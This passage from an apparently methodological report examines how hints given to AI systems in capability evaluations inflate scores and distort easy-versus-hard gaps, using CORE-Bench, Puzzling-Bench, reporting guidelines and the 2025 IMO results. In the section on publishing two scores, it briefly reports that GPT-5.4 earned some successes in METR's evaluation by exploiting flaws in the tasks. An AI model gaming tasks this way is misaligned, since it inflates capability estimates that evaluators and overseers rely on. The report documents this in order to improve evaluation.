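| Which item has the hint | Easy item | Hard item | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73% | 12% | 61 points |
| Only the hard one | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| Only the easy one | 95% | 12% | 83 points |
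| Both | 95% | 50% | 45 points |

The gap ranges from 23 to 83 points, even though the system and the items are the same in every row. Giving both items the same hint still narrows the gap from 61 to 45 points, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. The easy item could gain at most 27 points and gained 22, while the hard item could gain up to 88 and gained 38.

For a weaker system, the gap would widen instead. With θ = −3, the system solves the easy item 12% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time, a gap of 11 points. If both items get the hint, the rates rise to 50% and 5%, a gap of 45 points. In this model, the gap is largest when the two success rates are equally far above and below 50%, so a hint for both items widens the gap if it moves the rates closer to that position and narrows it if it moves them further away.

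The hint multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4 on either item, for any system, so the easy item's odds remain about 20 times the hard item's with or without the hint.

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) warn that some interactions disappear when the researcher measures the same results on a different scale. They draw on Geoffrey Loftus, who explained in a 1978 article that this can happen to any interaction unless the order of the conditions reverses. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan list the situations where the problem arises, including pass-or-fail outcomes and scores near a floor or ceiling, both of which capability evaluations often have.

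CORE-Bench is a real example. Siegel and colleagues tested both AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent, which they built from it. They mainly added a check on the format of the agent's report and advice for each level, such as installing the required software before running the code. They based the advice on failures in a separate set of 45 training papers. They call it "hints", but most of it is elicitation by the definitions in the first section, because it is the same for every paper.

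| Model and harness | Easy | Hard | Gap | Easy odds divided by hard odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AutoGPT | 35.6% | 6.7% | 28.9 points | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o, CORE-Agent | 60.0% | 21.5% | 38.5 points | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AutoGPT | 8.9% | 2.2% | 6.7 points | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CORE-Agent | 44.4% | 16.3% | 28.1 points | 4.1 |

GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 7 to 28 points, which suggests that the changes mainly helped at the Easy level, but its odds ratio hardly changed, which suggests that they helped about equally at both levels. For GPT-4o, the gap grew while the ratio fell. The ratios are rough, since Siegel and colleagues ran AutoGPT only once and its two Hard scores represent three tasks and one task out of 45. Still, whether the changes helped more on easy tasks depends on the scale. Points are better for estimating how many tasks a system will complete, and odds are better for judging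 whether help worked equally well on both groups. A report should give all four success rates, since readers can calculate either measure from them.

In the model, every hint reduces difficulty by a fixed amount, which is a simplification. Bolsinova and colleagues studied 89 translation exercises on the language-learning app Duolingo, where learners can look up words as they translate. They estimated each exercise's difficulty separately from answers given with and without this help, and the two sets of estimates didn't match. But the learners chose when to look up a word, so the mismatch reflects both which learners wanted help and the effect of the help.

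### When one step causes most of the failures

The logistic model treats an item as a single step, but an agent on a long task has to complete every step. If an agent succeeds at each of four steps 90% of the time and at a fifth only 5% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the task in about 3.3% of runs (0.9⁴ × 0.05).

A hint that settles the weak step raises the overall success rate to 66%. A hint that settles one strong step raises it only to 3.6%, and hints for all four would raise it only to 5%. One sentence about the bottleneck step can therefore raise the success rate far more than several pages about the rest of the task.

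*Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model longer and longer parts of a worked line of reasoning. On 68 to 75% of the problems, the model succeeded with one hint but failed with a longer one. The paper concludes that a few pivotal steps matter much more than the amount of reasoning supplied. Some of this fluctuation could also be ordinary variation between runs.

If easy tasks have five steps with a 90% success rate each, the agent completes 59% of them, 56 points more than for the hard tasks above. If only the hard tasks get a hint, and it guarantees success on their weak step, the agent does better on them (66%) than on the easy ones. If the easy tasks also get a hint that guarantees success on one step, both rates are 66% and the gap disappears. But in the logistic example, 45 points of the gap remained when both items had the hint. A gap that disappears when both groups have hints is therefore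 a sign that one step was causing it, as long as the scores aren't close to 100%.

Comparing an agent's scores across CORE-Bench's levels shows roughly how often it succeeds at each step. On Easy, where it was given the code's output, GPT-4o found the answers in 60% of tasks. Its Medium score was 96% of its Easy score, so running the prepared code rarely caused it to fail. Its Hard score was only 37% of its Medium score, so its main difficulty was installing the software and working out the command. This fits the failed runs, in which agents often got stuck trying to install the same library several times. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task increased GPT-4o's score on the Hard training tasks only from 26% to 31%.

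For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 44% for finding the answers, 73% for running the code and 50% for installation. Its Hard score is only 5 points below GPT-4o's, but finding the answers seems to be at least as much of a problem for it as installation. These estimates assume the steps are independent, and the advice in CORE-Agent's prompt also differed between levels. GPT-4o-mini's Easy score has a margin of error of 13.5 points, so its weakest step is uncertain.

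### Unequal attempts and different harnesses

The number of attempts can distort a gap as much as hints can. A system that solves a hard item 5% of the time has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12). If the system solves easy items 60% of the time and gets only one attempt at each, the gap appears to be 14 points, whereas it would be 55 points with one attempt at every item. Subtracting a pass@12 score from a pass@1 score, such as those OpenAI reported for different security benchmarks, is therefore a mistake. The same problem arises if an evaluator reruns only the hard items the system failed.

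Readers usually can't correct for this afterwards, because the calculation assumes that every hard item has the same 5% chance of being solved. If the system always solves one hard item in twenty and never solves the others, its pass@12 is also 5%. Real results lie between these extremes. On CORE-Bench's Hard level, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 22.2% and a pass@3 of 31.1%. If every task were equally likely to be solved, the pass@3 would have been 53%. To compare groups fairly, an evaluator needs the results of each attempt at each item.

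The gap between easy and hard scores can be just as misleading if the scores come from different harnesses, because it may have little to do with difficulty. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 solved 12 of the 45 Hard tasks with CORE-Agent and 5 with a general-purpose harness. Nadgir and colleagues found a larger difference on their corrected tasks, where GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent.

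### How hints narrowed a gap in Puzzling-Bench

*PUZZLING-BENCH*, by Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), shows what happens when only the harder items have hints. Its 23,777 puzzles, which include riddles, ciphers and logic problems, come from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles for others to solve. The person who posts a puzzle normally knows the answer and marks the correct reply. About a fifth of the puzzles have hints from the person who posted them.

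The main test uses 255 text-only puzzles, of which 40 have hints. A program first compares the model's answer with the reference answer, and if they don't match exactly, Claude Opus 4.8 judges whether they mean the same thing. For all the headline scores, the model saw each puzzle as its author posted it, including any hints.

To measure the effect of the hints, Sharma and colleagues reran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on all 255 puzzles without the hints. The prompts were identical in both runs for the 215 puzzles that never had hints, called "plain" here. The table includes only puzzles where both runs finished without a technical error.

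| | Sol, hints shown | Sol, hints removed | Opus, hints shown | Opus, hints removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain puzzles | 164 of 209 (78.5%) | 167 of 209 (79.9%) | 148 of 214 (69.2%) | 147 of 214 (68.7%) |
| Puzzles with hints | 21 of 38 (55.3%) | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 20 of 40 (50.0%) | 14 of 40 (35.0%) |
| Gap | 23.2 points | 35.2 points | 19.2 points | 33.7 points |

Both models did much worse on the puzzles with hints, even when they could see the hints, presumably because people add hints mainly to puzzles that others have failed to solve. Removing the hints widened the gap between the two groups by 12.0 points for Sol and 14.5 for Opus, so the published scores understate how much harder the hinted puzzles are for the models.

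The headline score barely reflects any of this. Four more successes out of 247 puzzles would add 1.6 points to Sol's score, and six more out of 254 would add 2.4 points to Opus's. Hints change the headline score by the hint effect multiplied by the share of items that have hints, which here is about 16%. The actual totals changed by 0.4 points for Sol and 2.8 for Opus, because results on the plain puzzles also varied slightly by chance. An evaluator who checked only the headline score might decide that the hints could be ignored, though they account for about a third of Sol's unhinted gap and more than two fifths of Opus's.

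The evidence that these puzzles are harder is fairly strong. With hints removed, the 95% margin of error on either model's gap is about 17 points, roughly half of the gap itself. The evidence that hints narrowed the gap is much weaker, because it rests on four puzzles for Sol and six for Opus. Between 9 and 13 plain puzzles changed from right to wrong, and a similar number from wrong to right, even though their prompts were the same. That is about 5% in each direction. At that rate, about two of the 40 puzzles with hints would change in each direction even if the hints had no effect.

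If two puzzles changed against the trend, Sol solved six only with the hints and two only without them, which gives a z of 1.4 on McNemar's test. For Opus, the counts would be eight and two, and the z would be 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the widening of the gap is about −3 to 27 points for Sol and −1 to 30 for Opus. Both models changed in the expected direction, but they were tested on the same puzzles, so the two results aren't independent.

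The loss was mostly on puzzles with two or more hints. Sol solved 11 of 17 such puzzles with the hints and 7 without them, while Opus solved 9 of 19 with them and 4 without. On puzzles with a single hint, Sol's total didn't change and Opus's fell by one. Perhaps one hint is often too vague to help and a second clarifies it, but the groups are too small to test this.

Leaving out runs with technical errors can also distort a gap. Sharma and colleagues found that models run out of time most often on the puzzles that are hardest for them, so excluding those runs inflates slow models' scores. Grok 4.7's score fell from 55.0% to 50.6% when they recovered 26 of its missing results. Excluding these runs usually raises the hard group's score more than the easy group's, which makes the gap look smaller. The exclusions made little difference to the hint comparison. Even if all of Sol's missing puzzles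 count as failures, its gap is 24 points with hints and 35 without.

### Finding the cause with all four cells

To find out how hints affect a gap, an evaluator needs to run both groups of items with and without hints.

| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | A | B |
| Hard items | C | D |

The gap between easy and hard items is A − C without hints and B − D with them. The hint effect is B − A on the easy items and D − C on the hard ones. If only the hard items had hints, the published gap is A − D, which equals the unhinted gap minus the hint effect on the hard items. A published gap of 23 points could therefore come from an unhinted gap of 61 and a hint effect of 38, as in the logistic example, or from an unhinted gap of 23 and no hint effect.

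*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) shows that comparing only runs with hints can be misleading. The study tested how models judge claims about images, using prompts with a hint that either preserved the roles in the claim or swapped them. One Qwen3 model was about 5 points more accurate with role-preserving hints than with role-swapping hints, which makes the role-preserving hints look helpful. But compared with runs without hints, accuracy fell by 0.7 points with role-preserving hints and by 5.7 points with role-swapping hints. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from the harm done by the role-swapping hints.

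Puzzling-Bench lacks cell B, plain puzzles with hints, because nobody wrote hints for those puzzles. If hints multiplied the odds of solving them by as much as they did for the other puzzles (about 1.5 for Sol and 1.9 for Opus), Sol would solve about 86% of them and Opus about 80%. The gap with hints on every puzzle would then be about 30 points for both models, closer to the gap without hints than to the published one. This is only a projection from a few puzzles, and measuring the gap would require someone to write hints for the plain puzzles by a common rule.

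With all four cells, the pattern of changes narrows down the possible causes of the gap.

| What the hints do | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Scores barely change in either group | The hints don't supply what the hard items require, or the system already has that information |
| The hard items improve a lot and the easy ones barely do, although they have room to | The hints supply something that only the hard items require |
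| The odds improve by about the same factor in both groups | The hints are useful in general, and something else makes the hard items harder |
| One group improves and the other gets worse | The hints interfere with how the system solves one group, so the evaluator should read those runs |

Only the last pattern holds on every scale. For the others, the evaluator should compare odds as well as percentage points, and be careful when a score is near 0% or 100%.

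A common mistake is to test the hint effect in each group separately and compare which results are statistically significant. Suppose hints raise the hard group's score by 12 points and the easy group's by 8, and only the first result is significant. This isn't evidence that hints help more on hard items, because the effects differ by only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (*Interaction effect*, 2022) reviewed 645 neuroscience papers and found that 93.2% of the studies with a significant interaction interpreted it through separate pairwise comparisons, which they warn can mislead.

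The evaluator should instead average the items' hint effects within each group and test whether the two averages differ. If half of the items are easy and half are hard, detecting a 10-point difference between the two averages takes about four times as many items as detecting a 10-point hint effect overall. In the example from the previous section, that means about 620 items instead of 155.

If the budget doesn't cover running both easy and hard tasks with and without hints, the runs without hints should come first, because they measure the gap between the two groups without the effect of hints. The hard tasks can then be run with hints to show whether the hints remove the obstacle to solving them.

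## What a report should say about hints

Published guidance on reporting evaluations covers prompts, tools and budgets in some detail but hardly mentions hints. An evaluator can follow most of it and still not tell readers how much help the system had.

### What existing guidance asks for

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends what outside evaluators should report when they test frontier models. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices that CAISI released as a draft on 30 January 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for how AI developers' model reports should present chemical and biological benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers the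 Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers how to design benchmarks for agents and report the results.

| Document | Date | What it asks for about prompts and assistance | Are hints explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | May 2026 | The harness (which includes prompts), tools, elicitation methods, attempts and budget | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | January 2026 | Protocol settings, such as the number of trials per item | Not in CAISI's summary of the draft |
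| STREAM | August 2025 | Prompting, tools and budget; results under other test conditions; differences from the test that humans took | No |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | July 2025 | The capability tested, known flaws and their effect on scores, and baselines | No |

CAISI mentions hints in its separate advice on preventing cheating, but only to recommend keeping them out of the part of the prompt that states the rules.

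OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three claims an evaluation can support: that a system can do something when the setup draws out its best performance, that one system outperforms another under the same conditions, or that safeguards withstand an attack. OpenAI wants evaluators to report which claim their results support, what the tasks involve, which system and budget they used, how they elicited the result and how they checked that it was valid. The playbook doesn't use the word "hint". A careful evaluator would probably mention hints under "harness" or "elicitation methods", where a reader could easily mistake them for general advice.

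What a report should say about a hint depends on which of the three kinds of claim it makes. For a capability claim, OpenAI recommends the tools and budget that "a capable user would reasonably use". The same standard works for hints, so the report should explain why such a user would have the information. In a comparison, both systems need the same hints. In a safeguard test, a hint might be inside knowledge of how the safeguards work. OpenAI warns that giving the attacker too large a budget can overstate the danger, and too much knowledge would do the same.

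OpenAI recommends calling a result a lower bound when performance is still rising at the highest budget tested. If the runs included hints, the score is a lower bound only on what the system can do with them. A reader who doesn't know about the hints would conclude that the system can do at least this well alone, when it might do far worse.

NIST's AI 800-2 draft seems to ask for much of the information that would reveal a hint. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes the draft's practices in detail, including documenting the protocol settings, considering item-level results as well as averages, and qualifying claims. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. A transcript normally includes the prompt, so a reader could find the hint there. The draft is especially relevant to agents because NAAIMES (2026),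 the international measurement network from the first section, leaves agent evaluations out of its best-practice document and refers evaluators to AI 800-2 and a few other sources.

STREAM comes closest to covering hints. To get full credit, a report must state any changes to someone else's benchmark, describe how the evaluators developed their prompts, and give the results of any tests under other conditions. It must also disclose important differences between the AI's test and the one humans took. An evaluator who added hints to a public benchmark should therefore say so. But if the benchmark is the developer's own, a report could probably meet all 28 criteria without revealing that some items had hints. The example prompt might come from an item without a hint, and a report can get full credit for the criterion on other conditions by explaining why the evaluators tested none.

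Hints can easily be mistaken for elicitation. The sample text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good reporting lists "Broke complex protocols into sequential questions" as an elicitation technique. If those questions reveal the protocol's steps, they are hints, like the guiding questions in Cybench. The sample also describes giving the model up to three more attempts, with varied prompts, at questions that scored low at first. It discloses both practices, as intended, but readers can't tell how much either one raised the score.

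STREAM also requires the information to be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule would help with hints because a phrase such as "CyberGym, level 1" would need an explanation.

In the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues define a valid task as one that an agent can solve if and only if the agent has the capability the benchmark is meant to test. A hint can break the "only if" part, because the agent may succeed without the capability that the hint replaces. The checklist has no item on hints, but it calls for evidence of how a benchmark's flaws affect its scores. Unhinted runs would provide that evidence if the benchmark's designers regard the hints as a flaw.

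Any additional requirements for hints should be few and quick to meet, because a longer checklist won't help much if evaluators don't follow it. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks, and none met every reporting criterion. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

### A minimum disclosure

The list below is this report's own synthesis of the existing guidance and the evidence in earlier sections. It is not a published standard.

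| What to disclose | The misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact text of the hints, or a faithful description | Readers imagine a vague nudge when the system had most of the method |
| Which items had hints | Readers take a gap between two groups of items to be entirely due to difficulty |
| Who wrote the hints, when, and from what | Readers expect the same benefit from hints by someone who hasn't seen the solution or the system's failures |
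| Whether human comparison groups had the same help | Readers believe that the system outperformed people who in fact had a harder task |
| Scores with and without hints on the same items | Readers credit the system with the work that the hint did |
| Attempts, budget and metric in each condition | Readers attribute the effect of extra attempts or a larger budget to the hint |
| The hint level, named beside the headline score | People quote the score as a measure of unaided ability |
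| Results for each item | Readers assume that the hint helped on most items when it helped a lot on a few |

If an evaluation has hundreds of hints, the report can give the rule for writing them and a few examples. It should say whether the examples are typical, as STREAM requires for sample questions. If the exact text has to stay private, the report should at least describe the kind of information the hints contain, such as a location, the order of steps or part of the solution. "Minor guidance" is too vague, because readers can't tell from it what the system still had to do.

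A report needs only one sentence on who wrote the hints, but that sentence should state whether they had already seen the system fail on the test items, as Ahmed and Khalil had when they wrote the Memphis notes.

For comparisons with humans, STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, already asks reports to state how much time people had, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. It warns that a badly run human test can set the baseline too low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Giving the model a hint that the human group didn't get has the same effect. The report should also say whether people had help that the model lacked, such as a briefing on the software.

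METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI describes in its playbook, is a good precedent for publishing two scores. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours, but some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. When METR stopped counting these, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers who see both figures and the reason for the difference can judge how much the result depends on whether those successes count, just as they can use hinted and unhinted scores to judge how much a result depends on hints.

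A report should also state the token budget, because it can affect scores as much as the hint does. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network attack, in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

A report should state the hint level in words beside the headline score, not just as a number such as "level 2". For example, "41% with the faulty file named" is short enough for a chart label or an abstract. If the report also has an unhinted score, it should give that score first.

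Item-level results let readers run a paired test, see whether two or three items account for the whole effect, and compare easy and hard items with and without hints if the evaluator ran all four combinations. Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. The Princeton researchers point out that one agent can always fail the same tasks while another with the same average fails different tasks on each run. If a hint helps the first agent solve a task it always failed, the hint probably supplied something the agent lacked. If the second agent solves a task with a hint, it might have solved it without the hint on another try.

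### The list filled in for an invented evaluation

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on 100 broken data-processing programs, of which 60 are standard and 40 are hard. On the hard ones, the prompt names the file that contains the fault. The evaluator's first draft reports the result like this:

> The system repaired 69% of the programs, more than professional programmers (58%), and its success rate was only 15 points lower on hard programs than on standard ones.

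Every number is correct, but readers will probably draw two false conclusions from them. The completed list shows why.

| What to disclose | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text of the hints | "The fault is in [file name]." Each program has about 64 files, so the hint is worth about 6 bits |
| Items with hints | All 40 hard programs and none of the 60 standard ones |
| Author, date and source | Two members of the evaluation team wrote the hints in March 2026 from the reference corrections, before the system had attempted any test item |
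| Human comparison | Twelve programmers each attempted a random 25 programs, without hints |
| Scores on the same items | 24 of 40 with the hint and 10 of 40 without it, an effect of 35 points (95% interval 19 to 51) |
| Attempts, budget and metric | One attempt per program and at most 2 million tokens in both conditions; a repair counts if all tests pass |
| Label for the headline score | "55% without hints; 69% with the faulty file named in hard programs" |
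| Item-level results | A file with one row per program and condition. The system repaired 9 hard programs in both conditions, 15 only with the hint, 1 only without it and 15 in neither |

The system repaired 45 of the standard programs, which had no hints, and 10 of the hard programs without help, for a total of 55 out of 100. The programmers also worked without hints, so 55% is the score to compare with their 58%. The system no longer appears to lead, and the difference is too small to show which is better. Without the hint, the system repaired 75% of the standard programs and 25% of the hard ones. That gap of 50 points is more than three times the gap in the draft.

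A better version of the sentence would be:

> Without hints, the system repaired 55 of the 100 programs, about the same share as professional programmers working without hints (58%). It repaired 75% of the standard programs and 25% of the hard ones. When the prompt named the faulty file, the system repaired 60% of the hard programs, which would bring the total to 69.

This version is about twice as long as the draft. The rest of the list fits in half a page and a data file, and the evaluator needed most of it to run the test. The exception is the unhinted score on the hard programs, which requires 40 more runs.

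The item-level entry makes the evidence for the hint's effect easier to judge. With 15 programs repaired only with the hint and 1 only without it, McNemar's test gives z = (15 − 1) / √16 = 3.5. A reader who knew only the totals of 24 and 10 could work out that z was between 2.4 and 3.7. The effect is significant anywhere in that range, but for a smaller effect the range could easily include the threshold of 1.96.

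### Leaks, costs and borderline prompts

One objection to publishing hints is that they can give away the solutions. Future models may find the hints online or learn them in training, and then their "unhinted" runs will not be free of hints. In fields such as biology or computer security, a hint might also help someone do harm.

These are good reasons to withhold the text of the hints, but they don't justify withholding the rest of the list. A report can say that each hint "names the faulty file" and publish both scores without revealing any file names. STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report. For hints, the statement should confirm that the body read the full text and found the published description accurate.

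Even naming a hint's category can sometimes reveal too much. If a hint identifies which gene to change, saying so might point readers to the method. The report can then use a broader description, such as "identifies one component of the solution", and share the details only with the auditor. STREAM's redacted sample question hides the pathogen and the procedure but still shows the structure of the task, the approximate length of the missing parts and how difficult the question is compared with the others.

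If the only concern is spoiling the benchmark, the evaluator can publish some items in full and keep the rest private. CAISI recommends something similar for transcripts, because a representative subset lets outsiders look for problems while the other tasks stay hidden. It also suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request. Hints from the development set are the easiest to publish, since the evaluator won't use those items for scoring.

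Measuring the hint effect means running each item that has hints a second time, which is expensive when agent runs are long. A random sample of those items is often enough. Zhu and colleagues recommend sampling, with a measure of uncertainty, when evaluators can't afford to check a whole benchmark for flaws.

Suppose 400 items have hints and the evaluator reruns a random 50 without them, which adds 12.5% to the number of runs. If the hints change the result on 40% of items and raise the success rate by 30 points, the 95% confidence interval for their effect will extend about 15 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the hints helped considerably, but not to tell a 30-point effect from a 20-point one. Rerunning 200 items would halve the margin.

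The evaluator must choose the sample at random, before seeing which items the system solved. Rerunning only the successes would exaggerate the hint effect, because some of those items would fail on a second run even with the hint. If the evaluator lacks the budget for any unhinted runs, they should label the score as hinted and state that the size of the effect is unknown. A report can get full credit under STREAM by explaining why there were no unhinted runs, but the reader still won't know what the system can do without the hint.

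Almost any prompt narrows the search a little, so evaluators and readers may disagree about what counts as a hint. The two checks in the first section settle most cases. For the rest, the evaluator can publish the full prompt and let readers decide. The full prompt is everything the system can read when it starts, including general instructions, descriptions of its tools and any notes the evaluator left in its files.

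A report on a benchmark with hundreds of prompts can include one template and mark the parts that change from item to item. Most hints will be in those parts, because hints depend on the item's solution. But a hint can also be the same for every item, for example when all the items contain the same trap, so readers need to see the fixed text too.

Publishing the setup also exposes differences that nobody thought to mention. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and noticed the difference only because those evaluators had published their transcripts. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting. On CVE-Bench, CAISI found that its prompt had forbidden agents to look up any further information about a flaw. It considered downloading the program's source code legitimate, so it rewrote the rule to allow this. Both differences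 affect how much information the agent can use, so a reader comparing two scores would need to know about them, even though neither involves a deliberate hint.

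## Judging published evaluations that disclose or omit hints

Readers often have only a sentence or two from which to work out how much help a system had. How well they can do this depends on how exact those sentences are and whether other people include them when quoting the score.

### One sentence about hints

In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes an evaluation called OpenAI PRs, which measures whether models can do the work of its research engineers. The tasks come from pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that OpenAI employees wrote. The agent gets the code as it was before the change and a prompt describing what to change, and hidden tests check the result. o3 succeeded on 44% of the tasks and o4-mini on 39%.

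OpenAI discloses the hints in one sentence: "The prompts, unit tests, and hints are human-written." It doesn't say in that passage what the hints contained or how many tasks had them, and it gives no score without them. It is also unclear whether the agents that produced the 44% result received them.

A hint for such a task could be anything from a file name to most of the design. The prompt may also narrow the search, because someone who has seen the finished change can describe it precisely. A research engineer often has to decide what to change. The score therefore supports the claim that o3 can often write code that passes OpenAI's tests once a person has described the change and perhaps given hints. It is weak evidence on OpenAI's larger question of when models could automate the engineer's job.

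If readers know what share of the items had hints, they can put limits on the unhinted score. Assuming hints never make the system do worse, the unhinted score is at most the published score and at least the published score minus that share. If 10% of the pull requests had hints, o3's unhinted score would be between 34% and 44%. OpenAI's sentence doesn't rule out that all of them had hints, in which case the unhinted score could be anywhere from 0% to 44%.

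OpenAI was clearer about other tests in the same document. It labeled the hinted and unhinted conditions of its cyber range separately, for example.

The self-improvement section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) no longer lists OpenAI PRs, so it doesn't fill the gap. OpenAI explains that it has moved to more realistic tasks. It also found that an older test, OPQA, contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Such problems make a model look weaker than it is, the opposite effect of an undisclosed hint.

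### The Olympiad result that needed two hints

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, a gold medal took 35 of the 42 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions. That July, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported five solutions from a publicly available model. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, had scored the same model at only 31.6% of the points, even when it picked the best of 32 answers.

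Huang and Yang had Gemini write a solution, improve it, search it for errors and repair them, and they accepted a proof only if it passed five checks. This procedure is elicitation because it was the same for every problem. But they also suggested a method for two problems. For Problem 1, "the hint was to use mathematical induction", and for Problem 2 it was to use analytic geometry, which turns a geometric problem into algebra with coordinates.

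They disclosed this in the first version, with a caveat in the abstract and an explanation further down. They argued that such general hints give no insight into a particular problem and only shorten the search, since a system with many agents would try these standard methods anyway.

Zhang and colleagues made the same argument about weakness classes in BountyBench, and it is reasonable here too. If there were eight equally plausible methods, naming the right one would provide 3 bits of information, and a user without the hint would need at most eight times as many runs. The user would also have to recognise a correct proof. Huang and Yang found their automatic checker "quite reliable", but they hadn't measured how often it is wrong.

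The suggestions were still hints, because each would have been different if the problem had a different solution. The one for Problem 1 also helped with the difficult part. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), people find this the easiest of the six problems, yet no publicly available model solved it in MathArena's test. The reference solution by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, uses induction to remove one line at a time until only a small case is left. Even the experimental models from Google and OpenAI needed paragraphs of algebra for that step, which Chen covers in a sentence. The hint gave Gemini the kind of argument to look for, though not which line to remove.

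The first version used hints on two of the six problems, so without hints the model might have solved anywhere from three to five. Three solutions are worth 21 points, far short of gold, so the claim in the title depended on the hinted problems. Because Huang and Yang had identified those problems, they and their readers knew what to rerun without hints.

| Version | Problems 1 and 2 | Problems 3 to 5 | Solved without hints |
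|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Solved with hints | Solved without hints | 3 of 6 |
| Third (31 July 2025) | Solved both with and without hints | Solved without hints | 5 of 6 |
| Fourth | Solved without hints by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5; the hinted solutions moved to an appendix | Solved without hints by all three | 5 of 6 for each model |

For the third version, Huang and Yang removed the hints from the prompt and changed nothing else in their code. Gemini solved both problems again, though it took more attempts. They conclude that the hints "primarily improve efficiency rather than enabling a fundamentally new capability".

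The new solutions show that Gemini could solve the problems without being told the method. It is harder to judge how much the hints helped, because Huang and Yang's discussion gives no figure for the extra attempts. Suppose a hint raises the chance of success in one run from 1% to 20%. The number of runs needed for an even chance of succeeding at least once falls from about 69 to about 3. That is a gain in efficiency for someone who can pay for hundreds of runs, but for someone who can pay for only ten, the hint raises the chance of getting a solution from 10% to 89%.

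Better evidence came from a different contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The published code, run with Gemini, scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. MathArena ran the test rather than Huang and Yang, who had released the code before the contest and so couldn't have written hints for its problems.

Other people's summaries didn't always mention the hints. On 7 August, for example, Epoch AI wrote that a UCLA professor claimed to have got gold-medal performance out of Gemini "only with a scaffolding, no additional training whatsoever" (scaffolding is another word for the harness). It warned that nobody had independently verified the result. The description was fair because the third version had come out a week earlier, but it would have been misleading for the first version.

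### How a team leader could change the contest

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medalist, commented on AI results at the contest in July 2025, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes him at length. Tao argues that what a tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance it gets and with how people report the results, so capability is not a single quantity.

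Tao asks readers to imagine a team leader who bends the rules for the students. The leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks, computer algebra and the internet. The leader might also let all six students work on the same problem together, suggest promising approaches, and step in when a student spends too long on a bad one. The leader might submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody finds one. The students would still have written every solution, but Tao thinks a team that might otherwise miss even a bronze medal could reliably win gold under some of these rules.

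Suggesting an approach gives a hint, and rewriting the question can too. The other changes concern time, tools, the number of attempts and which results get published, so removing hints alone doesn't make an AI result comparable with a student's. Huang and Yang ran their procedure several times per problem, even for the hint-free solutions, whereas a student hands in one answer. Tao advises against simple comparisons without a controlled test, and said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results unless their methods were disclosed before the contest.

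Mowshowitz accepts these objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing models with each other. He argues that 99.99% of high school students would still almost always score zero if they had nearly all of this help at once. He makes exceptions for internet searches, formal proof assistants and hints clear enough to earn the first point on a problem.

He is probably right if the question is whether AI can do Olympiad mathematics at all. A claim to a gold medal is less secure. Google's and OpenAI's experimental models both scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, so help on one problem could have decided whether either model reached it.

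Google DeepMind said it had added "some general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems" to Gemini's instructions. If the text was the same for all six problems and DeepMind wrote it before seeing them, it was elicitation. DeepMind's statement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, doesn't include the text, so readers can't check either condition. Huang and Yang also called their suggestions general, even though they suggested a different method for each problem. Readers therefore can't tell what kind of help a system had from the words "general" and "hint" alone.

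Official grading doesn't settle whether a model was given hints either, because graders can tell whether a proof is correct but not who suggested the approach. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's score. But in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes him as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including whether any humans were involved.

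### How a condition gets lost when people quote a score

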